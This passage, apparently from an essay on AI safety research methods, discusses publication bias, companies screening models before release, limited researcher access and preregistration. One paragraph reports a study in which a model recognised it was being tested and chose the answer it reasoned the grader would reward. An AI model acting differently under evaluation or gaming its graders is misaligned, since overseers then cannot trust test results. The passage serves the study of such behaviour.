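Striking failures are probably also easier to publish than uneventful tests. Suppose 40 teams look for an alarming trait in a model that doesn't have it, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, two teams will get one. If both of them publish but only four of the other teams do, a third of the published studies will report a trait the model doesn't have. Nobody seems to have measured how large this bias is in AI research.

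Other kinds of selection make models look *better* than they are. Companies have good reason not to release a model that behaves badly in their tests, so the models that outsiders can study have already been screened. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues show a model choosing the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Like a defendant's testimony about his own motives, its answer is weak evidence, so the researchers changed beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt.

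Limited access also restricts the evidence, much as it does for historians. Apollo Research could examine unfinished versions of o3 because OpenAI collaborated on the study, whereas anyone can download the intermediate versions of Olmo 3. Researchers could reduce the other biases by announcing their models and questions in advance and publishing whatever they find. vigji posted the code, the training documents and every test output with the null result, so others can check whether the effect was absent or the experiment failed to detect it.
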